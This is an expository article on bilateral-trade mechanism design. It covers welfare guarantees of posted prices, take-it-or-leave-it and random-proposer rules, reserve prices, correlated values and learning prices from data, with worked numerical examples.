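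In September 2026, Lin and colleagues proved that the best posted price always secures at least 0.738024 of first-best welfare and that no larger share can be guaranteed. Tao Jiang, Minbo Gao and Shaowei Cai independently found the same number that month. Lin and colleagues also checked their proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

#### The worst priors

Under the priors that bring the share close to 0.738, the buyer's value is usually moderate but very rarely enormous. In one such pair of priors, scaled for convenience, the buyer's value is roughly between 0.26 and 0.61 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and about 356 in the remaining case. The seller's value is 0 about 49 percent of the time and otherwise falls in roughly the same 0.26 to 0.61 range.

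Every buyer accepts a price just below 0.26, but only the sellers with a value of 0 do, and they make up about 49 percent of sellers. The buyer's value averages about 0.73, so the expected gains are about 0.49 × 0.73, or 0.355. Every seller accepts a price just above 0.61, but only the rich buyer does. A sale then happens one time in 1,000 and is worth about 356, so the expected gains are again about 0.355. The values between 0.26 and 0.61 are distributed so that every price in that range gives the same expected gains. The first-best gains are about 0.556. Welfare also includes the seller's average value of 0.212, so the best price achieves 0.567 out of a possible 0.769, or 73.8 percent.

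As the rich buyer becomes rarer and correspondingly richer, the share falls towards 0.738024. For every pair of priors, some price captures strictly more than that.

#### How the proof works

To prove that a share β of first-best welfare is guaranteed, it is enough to find, for every buyer's prior, one lottery over prices that works for all seller values. For each seller value s, the lottery's expected gains must be at least β·(first-best gains) − (1 − β)·s. Averaging over s then gives the share β.

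Liu, Ren and Wang found the price probabilities that meet this target exactly for every seller up to a cutoff, above which the target is negative. If these probabilities add up to at most 1, they form a lottery and the guarantee holds. The remaining step is to find the buyer's prior that makes their sum largest. Lin and colleagues did this by writing the largest sum minus the sum for any other prior as a total of nonnegative terms.

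By the posted-price theorem, the upper bound of 0.738024 on the guarantee also applies to every DSIC rule that is individually rational and balances the budget in every outcome. Rules outside that class can do better, such as Dobzinski and Shaulker's, which guarantees 0.746 but gives only one trader a dominant strategy.

A single price also does worse when the seller owns two units and must sell both at the same price per unit. Lin and colleagues constructed priors under which no such price achieves more than 0.7291 of first-best welfare, confirming a conjecture of Giambartolomei and de Keijzer.

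#### The same prior on both sides

Kang and colleagues proved that with a common prior the guarantee rises to (2 + √2)/4, or about 0.854. The worst case again includes a rare, very high value, which contributes 0.41 of the mean. Otherwise, in units of the mean, each trader's value is 0 with probability 0.41 and close to 1 with probability 0.59. A price equal to the mean yields expected gains of 0.41 out of a possible 0.66. Adding the seller's average value of 1 to both gives 1.41 out of 1.66.

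### The guaranteed share of the gains

A welfare guarantee may not guarantee any of the gains from trade. Blumrosen and Dobzinski observe that if the first-best gains make up a fraction c of first-best welfare, then a price that secures a share x of welfare secures at least (x + c − 1)/c of the gains. With x = 0.738, this bound is positive only if c is above 0.262. In the uniform example c is 1/4, so the welfare guarantee alone does not rule out a price that yields no gains.

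Lin and colleagues found the exact guarantee for the gains. It depends on how large the first-best gains are compared with the seller's average value:

| First-best gains as a multiple of the seller's average value | Share of the gains that the best price always secures |
|---|---|
| about 2.6 | 64 percent |
| 1 | 54 percent |
| 1/10 | 36 percent |
| 1/100 | 26 percent |

The welfare guarantee is lowest in the first row. In the uniform example the multiple is 1/3, so the guaranteed share is between 36 and 54 percent, well below the 75 percent that the best price achieves for those priors.

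When the multiple κ is very small, the guaranteed share is approximately 2/ln(1/κ). It therefore tends to zero as κ does, which the example with exponential densities shows is unavoidable, but so slowly that squaring κ only halves it. The approximation is accurate only for extremely small κ. At κ = 1/100 it gives 43 percent, while the guaranteed share is 26 percent.

### Pricing with only part of the prior

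Cai and Wu prove that a designer who knows only one prior, either the buyer's or the seller's, can guarantee the same share of the optimal welfare as one who knows both, provided she can post a random price. The problem amounts to a game in which the designer picks a lottery over prices and an opponent picks the missing prior. If she moves second, she knows both priors and can secure 0.738 of the optimal welfare. By the minimax theorem, she can secure just as much by moving first if she may use a lottery. A single price does as well as a lottery when she knows both priors, but it guarantees no more than half of the optimal welfare when she knows only one.

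Kang and colleagues reported that a designer who knows only the seller's prior can guarantee at most 1 − 1/e. Cai and Wu explain that this limit applies only to lotteries like Blumrosen and Dobzinski's, which draw the seller's acceptance probability from the same distribution whatever her prior is. A lottery that adapts to the shape of the prior does better. Even a designer who knows only the mean of one trader's value can guarantee 2/3, also with a random price, and no posted-price rule that uses only this mean can guarantee more.

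#### One past value

Suppose the friend knows only what one earlier piano was worth to its owner. If she posts that value as the price, it achieves at least half of first-best welfare, whatever the buyer's prior. If buyers and sellers share a prior, it achieves three quarters of first-best welfare and exactly half of the gains from trade.

The result for the gains follows from symmetry, because the price, the seller's value and the buyer's value are then three independent draws from the same distribution. Call the three numbers low, middle and high. All six ways of assigning them are equally likely, and a sale takes place only if the seller has the low number, the price is the middle one and the buyer has the high one. The expected gains are therefore one sixth of high minus low. Under the first-best rule, trade takes place in the three cases where the buyer's value exceeds the seller's,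 with gains of high minus low, high minus middle, and middle minus low. These add up to twice high minus low, so the expected first-best gains are one third of high minus low, and the posted price captures exactly half of them.

The three-quarters bound on welfare follows from the bound of half on the gains, because max(s, b) is never more than s + b. With a common prior, the first-best gains are therefore at most the seller's average value, and so at most half of first-best welfare. Losing half of the gains then reduces welfare by at most a quarter. Liu, Ren and Wang show that with one past value, no posted price, random or not, can guarantee more than half of the gains or three quarters of the welfare.

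A few more past values improve the welfare guarantee considerably. Cai and Wu sort the values from earlier sellers and choose one as the price, with probabilities that depend only on its rank. If the buyer and seller have the same prior, five values bring the guarantee within 1 percent of the best that any posted price can offer. If their priors differ, three values raise the guarantee from 0.5 to 0.578.

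#### Larger data sets

If all values are between 0 and 1, a designer needs about 1/α² past pairs of values to find a price whose expected gains are within α of the best, and that many are enough apart from logarithmic factors. She can choose the price that would have produced the largest gains in the data. *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* points out that this method can expose the traders behind the data, because changing one pair of values may change the price completely.

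The paper therefore requires differential privacy, which means that changing one pair can only slightly alter the probability of any price. For some priors, this is incompatible with choosing a good price. If nearly all the gains come from pairs whose values lie in the same tiny interval, a good price must fall inside it, and so reveals where those values were. If no small range of values is too likely, a good price can be chosen privately. This again takes about 1/α² pairs, plus a number proportional to 1/α that grows as the privacy requirement becomes stricter.

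### Learning the price from repeated sales

Suppose a platform starts with no data, serves T pairs of traders one after another, offers each pair a price, and sees only whether they accept. Computer scientists measure its performance by its regret, which is the total gains from trade at the best fixed price minus the total gains it achieves. Learning is difficult because the traders' responses do not reveal how much each would have gained, so the platform also has to try prices it expects to be poor.

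In *Tight Regret Bounds for Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade*, Chen, Jin and colleagues determine how fast the regret must grow when the platform may lose money on some pairs as long as it makes up the loss on others. If the traders' values are independent, the best possible regret over T pairs grows like T to the power 2/3, apart from logarithmic factors. The average loss per pair then shrinks like one over the cube root of T, which is about 0.01 after a million pairs if we ignore constants. If the values are correlated, or if an adversary chooses them, the regret grows at least like T to the power 3/4, which makes the average loss after a million pairs about 0.03.

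If the platform wants to maximize its own profit, a single price is the wrong benchmark, because the most profitable rule charges the buyer more than it pays the seller. Di Gregorio and colleagues instead compare the platform with the most profitable DSIC and individually rational rule. When the pairs of values come from a fixed but unknown distribution, even a correlated one, the platform's regret can grow as slowly as the square root of T, up to logarithmic factors. When an adversary chooses the values, no algorithm can make the average regret per pair shrink to zero.

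## Rules that give only one trader a dominant strategy

A posted price cannot depend on what only the traders know, but a designer can use more of their knowledge by letting one of them name the price. Suppose Peter offers Erika an amount for the piano, and she can only accept or refuse. Erika's dominant strategy is still to accept any offer that is at least what the piano is worth to her. Peter has no dominant strategy. A lower offer saves him money if she accepts but makes a refusal more likely, so his best offer depends on what he believes about her value. Nobody trades at a loss, and Erika receives exactly what Peter pays. As a direct mechanism, this rule is DSIC for the seller but only BIC for the buyer.

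### A buyer's offer in the uniform example

In *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, Jo (2026) assumes that a buyer with value b chooses the offer p that maximizes (b − p)·Pr(s ≤ p), his profit from a trade times the probability that the seller accepts. With uniform values this is (b − p)·p, which is largest at p = b/2. The buyer then trades with every seller whose value is at most b/2. For a given b, the expected gains from trade are the integral of b − s from s = 0 to b/2, which is 3b²/8. The average over b is 1/8.

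The best posted price, 1/2, also yields 1/8, and both rules lead to a sale a quarter of the time. The sales are different, though:

| s | b | Posted price of 1/2 | Buyer's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | no sale | sale at 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | sale at 0.50 | sale at 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | sale at 0.50 | no sale (he offers 0.35) |

In the last row, Peter offers Erika $350 for a piano that is worth $400 to her, so they don't trade, although he would have paid $500. Letting the buyer make the offer also changes how the gains are divided. Each trader expects a gain of 1/16 at the posted price, whereas under the buyer's offer the buyer expects 1/12 and the seller 1/24. If the seller makes the offer instead, she asks (1 + s)/2 and the two shares are reversed.

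The tie between the two rules depends on the uniform priors. In Blumrosen and Dobzinski's example with exponential densities, worthwhile trades are spread along the whole scale from 0 to t, but a posted price produces trade only between pairs near it. A buyer whose value b is well above 0 does best to offer about b − 1, so the price rises with his value. He buys whenever his value exceeds the seller's by at least about 1, and those pairs account for 2/e, or 74 percent, of the first-best gains. At t = 100, the best posted price captures 2 percent.

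### Choosing from a set of offers

Dobzinski and Shaulker considered BIC rules that don't use chance, never make a trader lose, balance the budget exactly and give the seller a dominant strategy. They showed in June 2026 that every such rule is some form of take-it-or-leave-it offer. As in the posted-price theorem, the seller's price cannot vary with her own report once the buyer's report b is fixed. Each report by the buyer therefore amounts to an offer p(b), which the seller accepts if s is at most p(b). By choosing a report, the buyer chooses from the set of these offers, and because the rule is BIC, his honest report gets him the one he likes best.

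The designer therefore chooses only which offers to allow. Allowing one price gives a posted price, while allowing every price lets the buyer offer whatever he likes. The same holds with the roles reversed when the buyer, rather than the seller, has a dominant strategy.

These rules also require less agreement about priors than other BIC rules do. The buyer needs a belief about the seller's value, but the seller needs no beliefs. Only the designer uses the distribution of buyers' values, to choose the set.

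### A reserve price

When the buyer can offer any price, the rule secures at least 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent, of first-best welfare. It cannot guarantee more, because a buyer may prefer a small chance of buying at a very low price. Suppose the buyer's value is 1 and the seller's value is at most s with probability 1/(e(1 − s)), for s from 0 to 1 − 1/e. Every offer in that range earns the buyer the same expected profit, 1/e, so he may as well offer zero. Only sellers who value the item at zero, 37 percent of the total, then accept, and welfare is 0.63 instead of 1.

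Dobzinski and Shaulker therefore add a reserve price r, the lowest offer that the rule allows. They mention Priceline's "Name Your Own Price" service, which rejected customers' bids below a hidden reserve. To see how a reserve helps, suppose a buyer with value b offers r, and a share x of sellers accept. A higher offer p would have earned him b − p from each seller who accepted it. Since he preferred r, that profit cannot exceed (b − r)·x, which limits how many sellers can have values just above r. Adding up the gains he misses gives at most

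(b − r)·x·ln(1/x).

The factor x·ln(1/x) is at most 1/e. Without a reserve, the loss is therefore at most b/e, which gives the 63 percent. With a reserve of half his value, the loss is at most b/(2e), so the rule secures at least about 82 percent.

The disadvantage of a reserve is that buyers with lower values can't trade at all. For the same seller, and a buyer who makes the lowest of several equally good offers, the shares of first-best welfare are:

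| Reserve | Buyer with a value just below the reserve | Buyer with value 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 63 percent |
| 0.25 | 71 percent | 74 percent |
| 0.50 | 51 percent | 89 percent |

The shares in the two columns cannot both be very low. If excluding the buyers just below r loses a lot of welfare, many sellers must have values below r. Those sellers accept an offer of r, which helps when the buyer's value is above r. Dobzinski and Shaulker's "tradeoff lemma" gives the smallest share of first-best welfare above the reserve for each share below it. By choosing the reserve that equalizes the two shares, a designer who knows only the seller's prior can guarantee 71 percent of first-best welfare whatever the buyer's value. A single posted price chosen from the same information guarantees only half.

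A designer who knows both priors can guarantee 74.6 percent. Dobzinski and Shaulker bound the share for many reserves at each buyer value, then use a linear program to find the buyer's prior for which the best of these reserves does worst. They also use the fact that little is lost when the buyer's value is only slightly above the reserve, because he either buys the item or leaves it with a seller who values it almost as much as he does.

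No posted price can guarantee more than 73.8 percent. The best reserve does at least as well as the best posted price, because every sale that would take place at a posted price of r also takes place when r is the reserve. A buyer who would accept r offers at least r, and a seller who would accept r accepts that offer. In the uniform example, the expected gains are exactly 1/8 for every reserve from 0 to 1/2, so raising the reserve within that range only transfers money from buyers to sellers.

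Dobzinski and Shaulker's guarantee was the best known for any BIC rule when they published it. In September, Liu and colleagues proved a higher guarantee of 88.8 percent for the second-best rule, but neither trader necessarily has a dominant strategy under that rule.

Letting the seller set the price gives no comparable welfare guarantee. Suppose the item is worth nothing to the seller, and the buyer's value is at least p with probability 1/p, for p from 1 to 1,000. Every price in that range earns her 1 on average, so she may ask 1,000. Expected welfare is then 1, compared with about 7.9 if the item always went to the buyer. A seller who refuses a buyer's offer values the item above that offer, whereas a seller whose own price is refused may have no use for the item she keeps.

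### A proposer chosen at random

The designer can toss a coin to decide which trader makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Brustle and colleagues first proved that this random-proposer rule always achieves at least half of the second-best gains from trade, and Hartline gives a short proof, which he credits to Ilya Segal. Making the best such offer gives a trader at least as large an expected payoff as any rule that respects the other trader's incentives and right to refuse. Whichever trader proposes therefore expects at least what the second-best rule would give them. Each proposes half the time, so together they expect at least half of the second-best total.

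In the uniform example the rule does better, achieving 1/8 out of 9/64, or 89 percent. Suppose instead that the buyer's value is always 1 and the seller's value is distributed so that every reasonable offer earns the buyer the same small expected profit, say 0.01. If the buyer proposes, he offers zero, and the expected gains are only 0.01. If the seller proposes, she asks for 1, every worthwhile trade takes place, and the expected gains are about 0.056. The average, 0.033, is 59 percent of the 0.056 that a better rule could achieve. The share falls towards one half as the buyer's profit shrinks.

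The second-best always achieves at least half of the first-best gains, so the random proposer achieves at least a quarter of them. Hartline also presents a direct argument for this bound. Fix the buyer's value b, and let m be the median value among sellers with values below b. For each of these sellers, with value s, split the gain b − s into the part above m and the part below it.

- If the buyer proposes, he can offer m. Half of these sellers accept, and he earns b − m from each. The part above m is never larger than b − m, so he gets at least half of its total.
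- If the seller proposes, she can ask for the value of a seller who ranks twice as high as she does, so a seller at the 10th percentile asks for the value at the 20th. The sellers below m then ask for less than b, and the buyer accepts. Their profits add up to at least half of the part below m.

The seller's plan doesn't depend on b, so the same plan works for every buyer. The proposers' best offers earn them at least this much. Each trader proposes half the time, so the rule achieves at least a quarter of the first-best gains.

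Researchers have since found better guarantees. Deng and colleagues had proved the first one, 0.12, and Fei raised it to 0.317 in 2022. Jo reached 1/π, or 0.3183, in July 2026, and two months later *The Power of Simple Mechanisms* (Bei, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reached 1/e, about 0.368. That paper shrinks the buyers' and sellers' ranks by two random factors whose product is always 1/e, instead of the fixed factor of two used above. The resulting offers earn the proposers exactly 1/e of the first-best gains on average. In markets with many buyers and sellers and restrictions on who can trade together, the natural generalization of this rule cannot guarantee a larger share.

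With one buyer and one seller, the exact share is still unknown, but it is below one half. Babaioff, Dobzinski and Kupfer gave an example where it is under 0.495. Cai, Gupta and colleagues used an AI-guided search to find one at 0.482, and Jo found one at 0.460. *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Shang and Chen, October 2026) lowered the upper bound to 0.437. Its construction starts with a seller's prior that cannot push the share below one half on its own, then repeatedly replaces the lowest-value sellers with a smaller copy of the whole distribution. Each copy adds its own loss despite its smaller size, because the buyer's prior gives every scale the same weight.

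The random proposer's guarantee therefore lies between 0.368 and 0.437, compared with one half for the second-best rule and zero for posted prices.

### When one value is a clue to the other

These results assume that the traders' values are independent, but in practice they are often correlated. For example, a piano in good condition is worth more to both Erika and Peter than a worn-out one. *Bilateral Trade with Correlated Values* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2023) shows that the buyer's offer still guarantees at least 1 − 1/e of first-best welfare for any joint distribution, while posted prices guarantee no fixed share.

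To see why posted prices do so badly, suppose there are ten kinds of item. The first is worth just over 1 to its seller and 100 to its buyer, the second just over 100 to its seller and 10,000 to its buyer, and so on. Each kind is 100 times rarer than the one before, so all ten contribute equally to first-best welfare. A posted price can fall between the two values for only one kind. The other nine stay with sellers who value them at about 1 percent of what the buyers would, so the price achieves about 11 percent of first-best welfare. With more kinds and wider gaps, the share approaches zero. If the buyer makes an offer instead, he can identify the kind of item from his own value, so he offers the seller's value and every worthwhile trade takes place.

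The proof of the 63 percent guarantee still works when the distribution of sellers a buyer faces depends on his value b, because it bounds the loss separately for each b, whatever that distribution is. The buyer then also needs to know how sellers' values vary with his own.

For some joint distributions, no rule that gives at least one trader a dominant strategy guarantees more than 1 − 1/e of the optimal welfare, so adding a reserve price or choosing the proposer at random cannot raise this limit. Even if neither trader needs a dominant strategy, a deterministic BIC rule that never makes a trader lose cannot guarantee more than about 74 percent. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* shows that DSIC rules guarantee no fixed share of welfare when values are correlated, even if the buyer may pay more than the seller receives.

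### Should both traders have a dominant strategy?

*Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (Börgers and Li, 2018) argues that simplicity does not require dominant strategies for both traders. It calls a mechanism strategically simple if a trader can choose well using only a belief about the other's value and certainty that the other is rational, without a belief about what the other believes. In the split-the-difference game, a seller has to predict the buyer's bid, which depends on what he thinks she will ask, which depends on what he thinks she believes about him, and so on. A seller who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer needs only a belief about the buyer's value and trust that he will accept any price below it. Traders in the level-k model who expect random messages would not meet the rationality condition.

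The main example is a price cap. The designer sets a cap, the seller may lower the price below it, and the buyer accepts or refuses. Every pair of traders who would trade at a posted price equal to the cap still trades, because lowering the price never makes a willing buyer refuse. Other pairs may trade too. With a cap of 0.5, a seller with s = 0.1 who believes that the buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 0.6 asks for 0.35. She can then sell to a buyer with b = 0.4, who would have refused to pay 0.5.

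The benefit of letting the seller lower the price depends on what sellers know and on how good the posted price was. A seller who believes the buyer's value is uniform on [0,1] would want to ask for at least 0.5, so a cap of 0.5 gives the same result as a posted price of 0.5. With a cap of 0.8, sellers with the same belief would often ask for less than the cap, and the expected gains from trade would be 0.125, compared with 0.08 under a posted price of 0.8.

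Börgers and Li also prove that the strategically simple rules for trade are exactly those in which one trader proposes a price from a fixed set and the other accepts or refuses. Their proof covers traders with any attitude to risk and any belief about the other's value. Dobzinski and Shaulker arrived at the same class of rules by requiring that one trader have a dominant strategy.

#### Paying for information

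Rules that depend on beliefs can encourage traders to spend money on learning about each other or on hiding what they know. *Information Games and Robust Trading Mechanisms* (Carroll 2019) cites evidence that parents in Boston gathered information about other families' choices under a school-admissions system in which honesty wasn't always best. Under a DSIC rule, nobody has a reason to gather or hide such information. Carroll asks whether that advantage makes up for the trades that DSIC rules prevent. He rates each rule by the expected gains, net of such costs, that it guarantees whatever opportunities the traders have to buy, sell, reveal or suppress information.

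His model gives each trader two possible values, as in Myerson's example, where the item is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer. With so few values, the best DSIC rule is better than a posted price. Carroll compares it with a rule under which the seller chooses between two prices, here $20 and $80, and the buyer accepts or refuses. If the $0 seller and the $100 buyer are equally likely to occur, his formulas give the following guarantees:

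| Probability of the $0 seller, and of the $100 buyer | First-best gains | Best DSIC rule | Two-price rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $4.60 | $3.25 | $4.00 |
| 20 percent | $10.40 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| 50 percent | $35.00 | $31.25 | $20.00 |

The two-price rule's guarantee comes from the profit each trader can secure without spending anything. The $0 seller can always ask for $20, which every buyer accepts, and the $100 buyer never has to pay more than $80. The two-price rule does better than DSIC rules when these two traders are rare, because most of the worthwhile trades are then between a $0 seller and a $20 buyer or between an $80 seller and a $100 buyer. A DSIC rule has to block some of those trades. When the $0 seller and the $100 buyer are common, they often meet, and the buyer would pay up to $60 to keep his value secret, because a seller who knew it would charge him $80 instead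 of $20. In Carroll's worst case, the traders waste money on preventing the release of information rather than on acquiring it.

Carroll proves that no other rule guarantees more than the better of these two, so the case for DSIC depends on the probabilities. He also assumes the traders are in equilibrium and have correct beliefs. Without that assumption, a trader might expect to learn the other's value for free but pay a million dollars for it. Every rule that gives traders a reason to seek information could then produce unlimited losses, so DSIC rules would automatically be best.

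#### When the proposer is wrong

The strongest reason to insist on DSIC is that beliefs can be wrong. If buyers in the uniform example think no seller values the item at more than 0.2, they never offer more than that, and the expected gains fall from 0.125 to 0.08. A posted price of 0.5 yields 0.125 whatever anyone believes.

A reserve or a cap limits this damage. With a reserve of 0.5, these buyers would have to offer at least 0.5, and the gains would return to 0.125. More generally, a designer who sets the reserve at the best posted price keeps at least 73.8 percent of first-best welfare even if buyers are badly misinformed, as long as those who would have accepted that price still make an offer. Only the improvement over the posted price depends on buyers' beliefs.

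The random-proposer rule has no such floor, so its guarantees of half of the second-best gains and 1/e of the first-best gains hold only if the proposers know the priors. A designer who doubts that they know the priors has to weigh that risk against the gains a posted price would lose. In the uniform example, a posted price of 0.5 loses nothing. In Blumrosen and Dobzinski's example with a large t, a posted price would lose nearly all of the gains that well-informed proposers could achieve.
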